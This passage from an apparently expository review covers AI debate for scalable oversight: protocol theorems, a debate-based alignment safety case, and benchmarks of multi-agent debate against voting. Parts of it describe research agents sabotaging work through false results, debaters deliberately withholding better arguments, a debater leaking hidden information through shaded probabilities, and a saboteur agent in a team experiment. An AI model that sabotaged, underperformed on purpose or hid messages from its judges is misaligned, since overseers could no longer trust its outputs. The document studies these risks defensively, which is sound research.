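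Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the large subclaims but no longer require Bob to find the false one. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and otherwise loses in proportion to it.

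Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. These figures are consistent because he is sure that exactly one subclaim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing, and hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

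However, Bob can give the same figures when all ten subclaims are true. Alice then gains 0.1 whichever subclaim she picks, but Bob has denied a true conclusion for only a small penalty. The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

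- **A chain of ten steps, all of which must hold, has ρ = 10.** An error placed in one step at random makes each step wrong only 10 percent of the time but the conclusion wrong every time.
- **A majority of 40 out of 60 studies has ρ = 4.** To remove the majority, at least 10 of the 40 supporting studies must be wrong, so on average each of them must be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

If an honest Alice has a stable argument and knows the answers to all its subclaims, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. If she often lies, a suitable Bob can keep her expected payoff below that. The protocol rejects a correct argument if it is unstable, so Alice can't defend a truth that has no stable argument. Bob doesn't need stability to defeat a falsehood. The paper's July 2026 revision also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint,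 which had defined stability incorrectly.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/4,096, which is a weak training signal. The bound on Bob's effort contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy by correcting his estimates wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure because it requires the true answers, so the proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training will find one.

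### The price of a sensitive argument

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtain a stronger guarantee for the same class of arguments with a simpler game. Alice states whether each subclaim is true or false. If her conclusion is too sensitive to these answers, meaning that ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Bob can show this and she loses at once. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities computed from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on it.

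In the example with 60 studies, Bob picks at random one of the 40 that Alice counts in favour, so he doesn't need to know which claims are false. If her conclusion is false, at least 10 of those 40 are wrong, and he has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a wrong one. If each study's claim rests on 60 further claims in the same way, and each of those on 60 more, Bob has at least a 1/64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. Running the debate 191 times catches a lying Alice with 95 percent probability and takes at most 191 human judgements, whereas the full tree has 216,000 claims at the bottom.

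Prover-estimator debate guarantees accuracy only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays. Li, Xun and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for each question separately, and each side's honest strategy works whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only as a black box. Such a protocol needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρ^d, even if Bob is honest and works directly with the judge.

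This supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion, at least within this model. For an argument in which every step must hold, such as a mathematical proof, ρ equals the number of steps, and debate saves almost nothing over checking all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest, such as scientific conclusions drawn from many noisy studies.

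A second debater may be unnecessary for some robust arguments. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They show that a judge can check a single prover by testing a sample of the human answers, provided that changing a small fraction of them would not change the result. This robustness condition is a special case of stability. Their method also requires the entire computation to be fixed in advance, whereas the protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues lets Alice break her claims down as the debate proceeds. Still, the theoretical case for a second debater is weakest for the robust arguments on which debate works best.

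### How much the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the question and transcript the judge must read. Bob's six choices in the prime-counting game can be written as six bits, with 1 for upper and 0 for lower. This gives 111001, which is 57 in binary, the address of the error.

The general method works the same way. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's address, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then reads three values to check the gate. The authors apply this method to the judge's own computation and prove that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the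 question. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, and letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most a few of them.

The paper gives around 20 bits for a million-bit question, whatever the problem's complexity. But the formula depends on the size of the circuit, giving 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion, which is still very little.

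These small numbers are consistent with the ρ^d bound, because the debaters in this model have unlimited computing power and Bob can always locate the error. The judge's task is also mechanical and involves no human judgement. So reading the transcript need not be the bottleneck. If debate turns out to require a lot of resources, the more likely causes are Bob's search for the flaw and the human judgements needed when he can't find it.

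### From the theorems to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketched one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The case has four premises:

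1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent doesn't become much less honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Expecting debaters to become **good at the game** is an empirical bet with two parts. The first is that training converges, meaning it settles close to an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. Irving and colleagues describe how training might fail to converge. Both agents could become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could start lying again and win.

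Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* that play can approach a form of equilibrium in games with as many possible moves as there are sentences. The number of rounds needed grows with the length of the messages, not with the much larger number of possible messages. But each player needs a procedure that finds the best reply to the opponent's past play, with some random noise added. Nobody has shown that training a language model amounts to such a procedure.

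The other part is exploration, because training can reward only what an agent tries. An agent that never tries a better argument won't learn it, and a capable agent might avoid trying one on purpose. Buhl and colleagues assume guarantees about exploration that none of the debate theorems provide. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to judge whether training has worked. This helps only if Bob is playing close to his best, because a poorly trained Bob would let a dishonest Alice score well too.

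Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, good players give correct answers in prover-estimator debate. Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε if both debaters are within ε/ρ^(d+1) of their best possible payoffs, the arguments are stable, and Alice knows the answers to the subclaims. The stability and knowledge conditions must each hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1). To guarantee 95 percent accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels (d = 5), ε must be 0.01. These two conditions may then each fail on no more than about one question in 400,000, and the payoffs must be within about 0.0000024 of the best. Real debates might work under much looser conditions, but that would have to be shown empirically because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

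The proofs also define the correct answer as the one that follows from the human judgements. If people are systematically wrong about something, a perfectly trained debater will give the answer that follows from their mistake. A judge who is convinced that 57 is prime will award Alice the prime-counting debate every time. A majority vote among several judges doesn't remove a mistake they share.

Stability gives only limited protection against such mistakes, because the damage can grow by a factor of ρ at each level. With ρ = 4 and five levels, errors on one judgement in a thousand could overturn the conclusion if they fell in the worst places. A second empirical assumption is therefore that human errors aren't systematic. Experiments can measure how often judges go wrong, but only on questions whose answers the experimenters know.

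Even if the theorem holds and the verdict is honest, a debater may still have room to influence the people who read its arguments. Holland and colleagues study a debater that wants both to win and to convey something unrelated to the question. In the doubly-efficient protocol, Alice's probabilities need only be accurate within a tolerance, so she can shade each one slightly without losing. The information she reveals this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose a check for persistent deviations across rounds, which limits this particular channel but gives the judge more work.

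That the agent will stay honest in use is another empirical assumption. The equilibrium theorem covers only questions drawn from the training distribution, and the questions the agent meets in use may differ. Buhl and colleagues propose to continue training during deployment. In the doubly-efficient proposal, the models also keep debating in use, without a human judge, and people trust Alice's output unless Bob objects, which works only as long as Bob remains able and willing to object.

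How much error is acceptable depends more on the setting than on the agent. At 95 percent accuracy, one answer in twenty is wrong, and a guarantee of average accuracy allows those errors to fall on the questions that matter most. A company that repeats important experiments can tolerate some false results, but good average accuracy does not protect against an error in a single irreversible action. The question-by-question guarantee of Li, Xun and colleagues would be more useful for such actions, though it would require running the debate many times before acting, with a human judgement at the end of each run.

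## Benchmark tests of debate against voting at equal cost

The theorems about peer debate don't establish whether agents gain more from each other's reasons than they lose by copying each other, so this has to be tested experimentally. The results depend heavily on what debate is compared with. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The model scored 65.3 percent when it answered directly and 74.7 percent with debate in the style of Du and colleagues. But a single answer scored 80.7 percent when the prompt told the model to think step by step, and a vote over such answers scored 82.1 percent.

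Comparing debate with a single answer can overstate the benefit of debate in two ways. The debaters may have a better prompt, and they also produce several answers, which would beat one answer in a vote even if no agent read another's. Zhang and colleagues tested five debate designs on nine benchmarks with four models. With GPT-4o mini, the designs beat direct answers in 34 of 45 comparisons, which agrees with the early papers. Against one step-by-step answer, no design was significantly better in more than 20 percent of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Voting usually scored highest where a program could count the answers. One exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where debate scored 75.4 percent and voting 74.0 percent.

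Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven benchmarks with each of two small models. Averaged over the 14 model-benchmark combinations, a single agent's answer was correct 67.0 percent of the time, a two-round debate 71.5 percent and a vote of five 74.7 percent. The five votes were the debaters' own first answers, so on average, voting on those answers immediately was more accurate than debating them.

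The results behind that average varied by task. With Qwen2.5-7B, debate beat the vote on four of the seven benchmarks and tied on a fifth. It lost on the other two, scoring 76 percent against 99 on arithmetic and five points lower on grade-school maths problems. Wrong sums tend to scatter over many different numbers, so a vote filters them out easily, whereas wrong answers to a multiple-choice question often coincide. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote won on five of the seven benchmarks. Longer debates did worse with both models, and Qwen's average fell from 73.8 percent after two rounds to 70.5 after five.

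### Nine answers against nine

A fairer test lets the vote use as many answers as the debate produces. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) did this in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* with 23 openly available models of 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Three agents each answered and then revised twice, producing nine answers, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Each task had 100 questions except the last, which had 40 people to write about.

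| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies: share of checkable claims that are correct | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on the three question sets that left room for improvement. Compared with a majority vote over nine answers, it tied on three of the four question sets and lost on the common-sense set. The biography result is harder to interpret because biographies can't be put to a majority vote, so the control pooled the claims from nine biographies instead. Debaters and voters wrote about the same amount of text, but debaters also read each other's answers, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as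 long.

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate run with ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6 percent to 87.2 percent after one exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds. Debate changed 7.6 percent of the agents' answers from wrong to right and 4.0 percent from right to wrong. Voting over nine independent answers removed as many errors without having agents read each other's answers.

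Ferreira and colleagues also found that the transcripts of five long-winded models exceeded the amount of text a model can take in at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. In one comparison with voting, debate trailed by 1.8 points before the researchers raised the limit and by 0.1 afterwards. On the hardest questions, a cap on the length of the voters' answers had instead given debate a false lead. Older studies that didn't check for such faults may have errors of a similar size, in either direction.

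Two other experiments compare having agents read each other's answers with other uses of computation. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared debate and voting under token limits from 6,000 to 32,000. The differences ranged from 0.4 points in favour of voting to 0.7 in favour of debate, all within the margin of error. Both methods generally beat one agent writing a single longer solution. On grade-school maths, for example, debate among copies of Falcon3-7B scored 91.4 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for a single long solution.

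In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Bertalanič and Fortuna had agents revise their own answers over several rounds without seeing other agents' answers. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Ministral-3-8B scored 24.7 percent with a single answer, 48.3 percent with this isolated revision and 20.7 percent with debate. This was the most extreme result, but isolated revision also matched or beat debate on hard MMLU questions for all three models. Improvement between rounds may therefore come from reconsidering the question rather than from the other agents' arguments.

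### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited the published tables of nine studies, which cover 516 combinations of a multi-agent system, a model and a benchmark. The audit counts communication as helping only if the system beat a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. It counts communication as not helping only if a baseline that used no more of that resource did at least as well as the system. By these criteria, the multi-agent system showed no gain in 356 combinations and a gain in 51, and the other 109 were undecided.

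The systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than votes or budget-matched baselines. In 123 comparisons, a system beat a single answer and the study also reported results for a vote. In 53 of these, the system did not beat the vote.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly multi-agent systems do. Six of the nine studies were sceptical tests of whether such systems work, and Zhang and colleagues alone supply 180 of the 516 combinations. The average deficit was only 1.2 points in studies that enforced a shared budget, though there were only two of these. Papers that introduce a method exaggerate its benefits. One method scored 8.9 points above the baselines in the paper that introduced it, but 2.4 points below the baselines in a later audit. The choice of comparison can therefore change the result by more than the difference in dispute, and the nine studies are better evidence that debate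 has no consistent advantage than that it is worse.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more options per question. Five agents debated for three rounds and scored 56.7 percent, using 19,571 tokens per question. The same number of tokens would produce about 22 independent answers, and a vote over 16 scored 58.1 percent. The 95 percent interval for debate's advantage over voting runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

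The content of the messages seems to have mattered little. When the agents read messages about unrelated questions instead of their peers' answers, they still scored 55.0 percent, less than two points below their score in the real debate. Debate also made the team's errors harder to spot for a user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability. After debate, the agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers.

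The experiment also tested mixture-of-agents. In this method, several models propose answers, the models in the next layer read all the proposals and write improved ones, and a single aggregator writes the final answer after the last layer. Unlike debaters, the models don't defend positions or carry a growing transcript from layer to layer. A two-layer version scored 7.2 points lower than voting when both used the same number of tokens (interval for the difference −11.8 to −2.8).

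### Tests that debate wins

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same benchmark. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with many settings of each method, using up to about 20 times the computation of one step-by-step answer. A single answer scored 64.3 percent. At their best settings, voting scored 68.7 percent, debate 70.0 and mixture-of-agents 71.4. A model that repeatedly refined its own answer did worse than a single answer, which conflicts with the success of isolated revision in *The Cost of Consensus*.

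*When Debate Helps* also reports that debate beat voting. With Qwen3-4B, four debating agents averaged 74.8 percent over eight tests, compared with 71.6 percent for a vote over 20 samples. Most of debate's lead comes from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50 percent and voting scored 30 percent. On the other seven tests, debate led by an average of about 0.8 points.

The main comparisons differ in what they held equal:

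| Test | Resource held equal | Vote | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues: two small models, seven benchmarks | None; the vote used less | 74.7 | 71.5 | −3.1 |
| Ferreira and colleagues: 23 models, four question sets | Number of answers | 84.8 | 84.4 | −0.4 |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi: Llama 8B, MMLU-Pro | Total tokens, roughly | 58.1 | 56.7 | −1.5 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues: Llama 70B, MMLU-Pro | Estimated processor time | 68.7 | 70.0 | +1.3 |
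| *When Debate Helps*: Qwen3-4B, eight tests | Number of answers | 71.6 | 74.8 | +3.2 |

(Some differences don't match the rounded scores exactly.)

Wunderlich and colleagues compared debate with voting by estimated processor time, which favours debate because debate involves a great deal of reading. By their formulas, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one, because the hardware can take in a whole input at once but must write one token after another. In the earlier example, where prompts and answers are equally long, a debate with three agents and three rounds uses as many tokens as 15 votes but only about as much processor time as ten. Still, they found that voting stopped improving at around ten votes, so allowing more might not have changed their result much.

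Model size could also matter, since a 70B model may recognise a good argument better than an 8B one, but the evidence for this is weak. When Wunderlich and colleagues repeated their tests with the 8B model, some mixture-of-agents settings were still among the most efficient choices. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found mixture-of-agents clearly inferior with the same model on the same benchmark. The studies used different designs and cost measures, and either could explain the conflicting results.

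The results also depend on the task. Voting does exceptionally well on arithmetic, which makes up one-seventh of Choi and colleagues' average and doesn't appear in MMLU-Pro. The better debates were short. Wunderlich and colleagues got their best debate score from four agents with a single exchange, which avoided the later rounds that added nothing in Ferreira and colleagues' tests.

The results for debate may not really conflict. Each of Wunderlich and colleagues' scores has a margin of error of about three points. They also compared the best setting of each method on the same questions they had used to find it, which favours methods with more settings to try. An advantage of 1.3 points is well inside Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's interval. The disagreement about mixture-of-agents is too large to dismiss this way, and nobody has yet applied both cost measures to the same set of outputs.

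### Giving the agents different characters

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so designers often give each agent a different persona, hoping to vary their reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who communicates in koans. For each model, they picked the team whose persona descriptions differed most in that model's internal representation. These teams usually did worse than debaters without personas, by 2.1 to 4.4 points where the difference was statistically significant.

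To test whether the characters were too different to build on each other's arguments, Ferreira and colleagues also ran teams with nearly identical personas. These teams did even worse than the varied ones. They scored 4.3 points below plain debate on grade-school maths, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on common sense. On MMLU, the most varied team scored 2.9 points higher than the most similar one. The harm therefore came from playing a role at all, and variety slightly reduced it.

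Stronger models lost less to voting. With its most varied personas, the largest model tested, Llama-4-Scout, beat nine votes on MMLU and common sense, but only by four and two questions out of a hundred, respectively. Personas might help much stronger models, which these experiments didn't include. Varying how randomly each agent picks its words made a difference of at most 0.4 points on average.

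### Mixing different models

Zhang and colleagues argue that debate underperforms because the agents are usually copies of one model. Models with different training have different knowledge and make different errors, so they should have more useful information to exchange. Zhang and colleagues propose having each agent use a model drawn at random from a set for every response. This improved all five debate designs they had tested.

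But different models also make better voters, because their mistakes overlap less, so an improvement over single-model debate could come entirely from the vote at the end. The right control is a vote among the same models in the same proportions. Ferreira and colleagues ran this control for 80 teams of three models. The debates averaged 88.4 percent and the votes 89.4 percent. The interval for the difference (−1.6 to −0.5 points) excludes zero, and a second set of questions gave nearly the same result. Larger teams did somewhat better. Five debating agents drawn from four models did as well as 15 votes, and in one configuration they beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU.

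Mixing models can still be very useful without debate. Some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by ten points or more on knowledge questions. In those cases, debate improved on the best member by 13.5 points on average, and voting by 16.4. For someone with several small models, the evidence favours asking each of them one or more times and counting the answers.

A mixed team's results also depend on how strong its members are. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, teams of three strong models averaged 93.7 percent and teams of three weak ones 75.6, with the mixed teams in between. Wunderlich and colleagues found that a mixture-of-agents got worse when they added weaker members. Three 70B models proposing answers in two layers scored 70.1 percent, while a larger design with three 70B and two 8B models scored 67.5. Reducing the overlap between agents' mistakes doesn't guarantee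 a large gain either. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi paired Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the agents' errors fell by 0.175, but the vote improved by only 0.3 points.

Mixed debate might still work if each model reads only selected peers. *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five different models, each reading only the peers that a formula rated as useful to it. A peer's rating rises with its estimated ability, its average confidence and how much its past answers differed from the reader's, and falls if it has taken little part so far. On MMLU-Pro, this method scored 59.3 percent, against 47.3 for ordinary debate and 46.0 for a vote. The lead over ordinary debate is good evidence for selective reading because both had the same maximum of five rounds, but the lead over voting is weaker evidence because the vote had only one round of answers. Each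 test used only 100 questions.

### Debate among graders

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' work. Laddha and colleagues tested whether a panel that discusses each case is more reliable than one grader, using small models that had to decide whether a solution was correct. Graders saw the question, the solution and a reference answer. In the debates, three graders gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds, stopping if they all agreed. Otherwise, a majority vote decided the verdict.

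No debate scored higher than its strongest member. In the best cases, debates among three copies of one model scored less than a point lower. Debates among graders from different model families did worse, and the best of them scored 84.5 percent, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Unequal budgets don't explain the debates' lower scores, because the single grader used far less computation.

However, grading against a reference answer is an unpromising task for debate, because the grader often only has to check whether two numbers match. The best grader, Phi-4, was right 89.6 percent of the time when limited to ten tokens and 87.2 percent when allowed to reason at length. If extra reasoning makes one model less accurate, there is little reason to expect that reasoning by three models will help. Laddha and colleagues tested only this form of debate and only verdicts of correct or incorrect,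 so panels that judge the quality of essays or conversations could behave differently.

Personas affected the graders much as they affected the debaters. An instruction to be lenient cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8 percent to 76.6 percent, apparently because the model started accepting reasonable attempts as correct answers. The stronger Qwen3-14B lost only 0.1 percentage points. For a varied panel of small graders, using different models would be safer than giving one model different instructions.

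### Calling a debate only when it will help

Even if debate is no better than voting on average, it may be better on some questions. A system that recognised those questions in advance could use debate for them and voting for the rest, and so outperform either method alone. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, measured the potential gain. They gave two 8B models 300 questions that require combining several facts, and compared a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens.

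With Llama 3.1 8B, these scored 39.7, 40.3 and 43.7 percent. A perfect selector, which picks a method that gets the question right whenever there is one, would have scored 57.7 percent. With Ministral 3 8B, the perfect selector was also about 14 points ahead of the best single method, which in that case was the vote.

I would expect much of that gap to be unobtainable, though.

If two methods each have an independent 50 percent chance of getting a question right, a selector that knows the outcomes in advance scores 75 percent, even though nothing about the question predicts which method will succeed. The debate also had the advantage of using more tokens. Its median length was 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 26 to 117 for the vote, although both had the same limit.

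Disagreement among the sampled answers is the obvious signal for holding a debate. With Llama, all three answers differed on 74 questions, where debate corrected 16 wrong votes and overturned only 2 right ones. On the other 226 questions, it corrected 31 and overturned 35. Debating only when all three answers differed therefore raised accuracy to 45.0 percent, 1.3 points above debating every question. With Ministral, the same rule gained 1.7 points over always voting. Neither gain is statistically significant, and they are 11 and 19 percent of the gains that a perfect choice between voting and debate would have achieved.

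Debate is unlikely to do harm on questions where the votes disagree, but many of the questions it corrects are ones where most or all of the votes agree. With Llama, debate corrected the answers to 47 questions that voting had got wrong, and on 31 of these (66 percent) at least two of the three votes had agreed. Hu and colleagues describe all 31 as unanimous wrong votes, but by the counts in their table only 17 were unanimous. A rule that sends a question to debate only when all three votes differ would miss all 31. More elaborate rules, which also used the length of the question and of its source text, did no better.

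Hu and colleagues also asked Llama to criticise its own answer whenever the three votes were unanimous, so that a changed answer could trigger a debate. Llama changed its answer in all 127 cases, whether the original was right or wrong, which made the signal useless. The prompt had asked why the answer might be wrong, so the model may have just been complying.

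## Experiments on teams that seek agreement

In most of the benchmark tests, the agents were copies of one model, so none had much better grounds for its answer than the others. Members of a real team often know different amounts. When one member knows far more than the rest, discussion helps only if the others recognise this and act on what that member says.

Pappu and colleagues studied agreement-seeking discussions in teams of this kind. Two of their tasks are classic exercises for human groups. In Moon Survival, the team has crashed on the Moon and ranks 15 items by how useful they would be. In Lost at Sea, it does the same after a yacht fire. Rankings by NASA and the US Coast Guard serve as answer keys. In Student Body President, a hidden-profile task, the team ranks four candidates, and the facts known to every member favour a wrong order.

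The researchers made one agent an expert by giving it the official reasoning about every item, or all the unshared facts about the candidates. They ran each condition 30 times, using teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, or two of each. Current models far surpass both. A team's error is the total number of places by which its items are out of position. Random orders would have an average error of about 75 for the 15 items and 5 for the four candidates.

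| Task | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

### Finding the expert and using the expert

The design separates a team's failure to find its expert from its failure to use the expert's knowledge. The drop in error when the expert is named measures the first, and the gap that remains between the team and the expert alone measures the second. On Moon Survival, naming the expert didn't help, and the remaining gap was 10.6. On Lost at Sea, it reduced the error by 1.2 and again left a gap of 10.6. Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams mainly fail to use expertise. Student Body President fits this conclusion less well, because naming the expert reduced the error by 1.6 and left a gap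 of 2.0. When the expert wasn't named, those teams did worse than a random order, because the shared facts misled them.

The last column of the table shows that discussion does not in itself make a team worse. When all four agents had the expert's information, the team did about as well as one expert, although this control had only three runs per type of team. Teams do worse when three of the four agents know less than the expert. The final vote adds to the problem because the expert has only one vote in four and will usually lose if it persuades nobody.

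Weak instructions aren't the main reason teams do worse than their expert either. The message naming the expert already included instructions to adopt its complete ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging. An automatic search for better wording cut the team's Moon Survival error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The best prompt described copying the expert exactly as the safest strategy. Pappu and colleagues blame the deliberation itself, since this prompt leaves almost no deliberation. But the new wording also closed two thirds of the gap between the team and the expert, so instructions can change this behaviour considerably.

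In another condition, the researchers divided the expert information among all four members. On Student Body President, teams that knew who held which facts had an error of 3.8, compared with 2.6 for a single agent holding all of them. With 30 runs, that difference could be due to chance. On Moon Survival, the teams' error was 29.4, compared with 15.9 for the single agent. The comparison is demanding because no team member had all the information that the single agent had.

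### Compromise and deference

Pappu and colleagues wanted to find out why teams made poor use of their expert. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro label the turns in which agents disagreed about a ranking after learning who the expert was. It marked whether non-experts deferred to the expert or proposed a compromise, and whether the expert persisted or gave way. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94 percent of the labels.

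In one Moon Survival transcript, the team argues about where to rank a portable heater. The expert refuses to move it up because the crew is on the sunlit side and spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent says the expert has "valid points" but proposes eighth place as a compromise. NASA ranks the heater 13th, so placing it eighth adds five to the team's error.

The table below gives the correlation between each behaviour and the team's shortfall. A positive number means that teams showing more of the behaviour fell further behind their expert.

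| Behaviour | Moon Survival | Student Body President | Lost at Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44 | −0.68 | −0.06 |
| Non-expert compromises | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Expert persists | −0.27 | −0.57 | 0.20 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

Compromise was correlated with worse results on two tasks, but none of the correlations for Lost at Sea is statistically significant, and neither is the one for persistence on Moon Survival. Each column also pools conversations from three types of team. If one of the two models both compromises more and ranks worse, that difference could produce these correlations even if compromise caused no errors. The control with four experts is stronger evidence because the researchers changed who knew what.

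Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them compromise, but they did not test this by comparing trained models with the same models without that training.

### Larger teams and a saboteur

The shortfall grew as teams went from two members to four and eight, on all three tasks and whether or not the researchers named the expert (the correlations range from 0.32 to 0.59). But each team had only one expert, whose share of the votes fell from a half to an eighth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of adding less knowledgeable members. Adding agents slightly improved accuracy in *Voting or Consensus?*, where no agent had privileged information.

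The same tendency to average may protect a team against a bad member. In another experiment, one agent was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team, while the others had only their general knowledge. The teams' rankings got only slightly worse. But each condition had just three runs, and the worst possible ranking is easy to distrust because it puts oxygen near the bottom of a list of items for the Moon. A saboteur that argued for a few plausible mistakes would be a harder test.

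### How large the benchmark gaps are

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that teams fell short of their experts by 6.3 to 41.1 percent. These figures depend on an unusual definition of the expert, as the full results (in percent correct) show:

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Best single model | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
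|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The "expert" is whichever member was right on each question, so the gaps compare the team with the last column. No single model scored that high, and luck raises the figure on multiple-choice tests. If four models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 68 percent of the time. The 41.1 percent gap also comes from teams that didn't know who the expert was, although the abstract and conclusion attribute it to teams that did. When the expert was named, the same calculation gives gaps of 3.7 to 24.2 percent.

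Teams without the name scored one or two percentage points below the best single model on most of the benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. Teams with the name beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (83 percent to 78) and Humanity's Last Exam (36 percent to 29).

This result doesn't show that such teams are better than their best member, because naming the expert gave them a hint. The researchers used the answer key to pick the expert for each question, and the optimised prompt for SimpleQA even described the expert's first answer as "known to be correct". The best single model had no such help. An agent that copied the named expert would have scored 47.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. The team scored 36 percent, so it achieved less than half of the gain the hint made possible.

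The most encouraging result for discussion is that it beat voting on every benchmark and doubled the score on Humanity's Last Exam (first two columns). GPT-5 alone answered 29 percent of that test correctly, and the other three models 12.5 to 15 percent. In a vote, the weaker models often outvote GPT-5 when it is right. Discussion recovered nearly all of GPT-5's advantage, even though nobody identified it as the strongest model. The vote used fewer answers, but extra votes from the weaker models probably wouldn't have closed so large a gap.

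MATH-500 is the exception, because the form of discussion mattered there. Ordinary discussion scored 63 percent, peer debate scored 70, and a version that let agents stay silent when they had nothing to add scored 71. All three scored below the team's best member, which reached 73.5. Someone who already knows which model is strongest would do about as well by asking it alone, with much less computation.

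### Stopping at agreement or taking a vote

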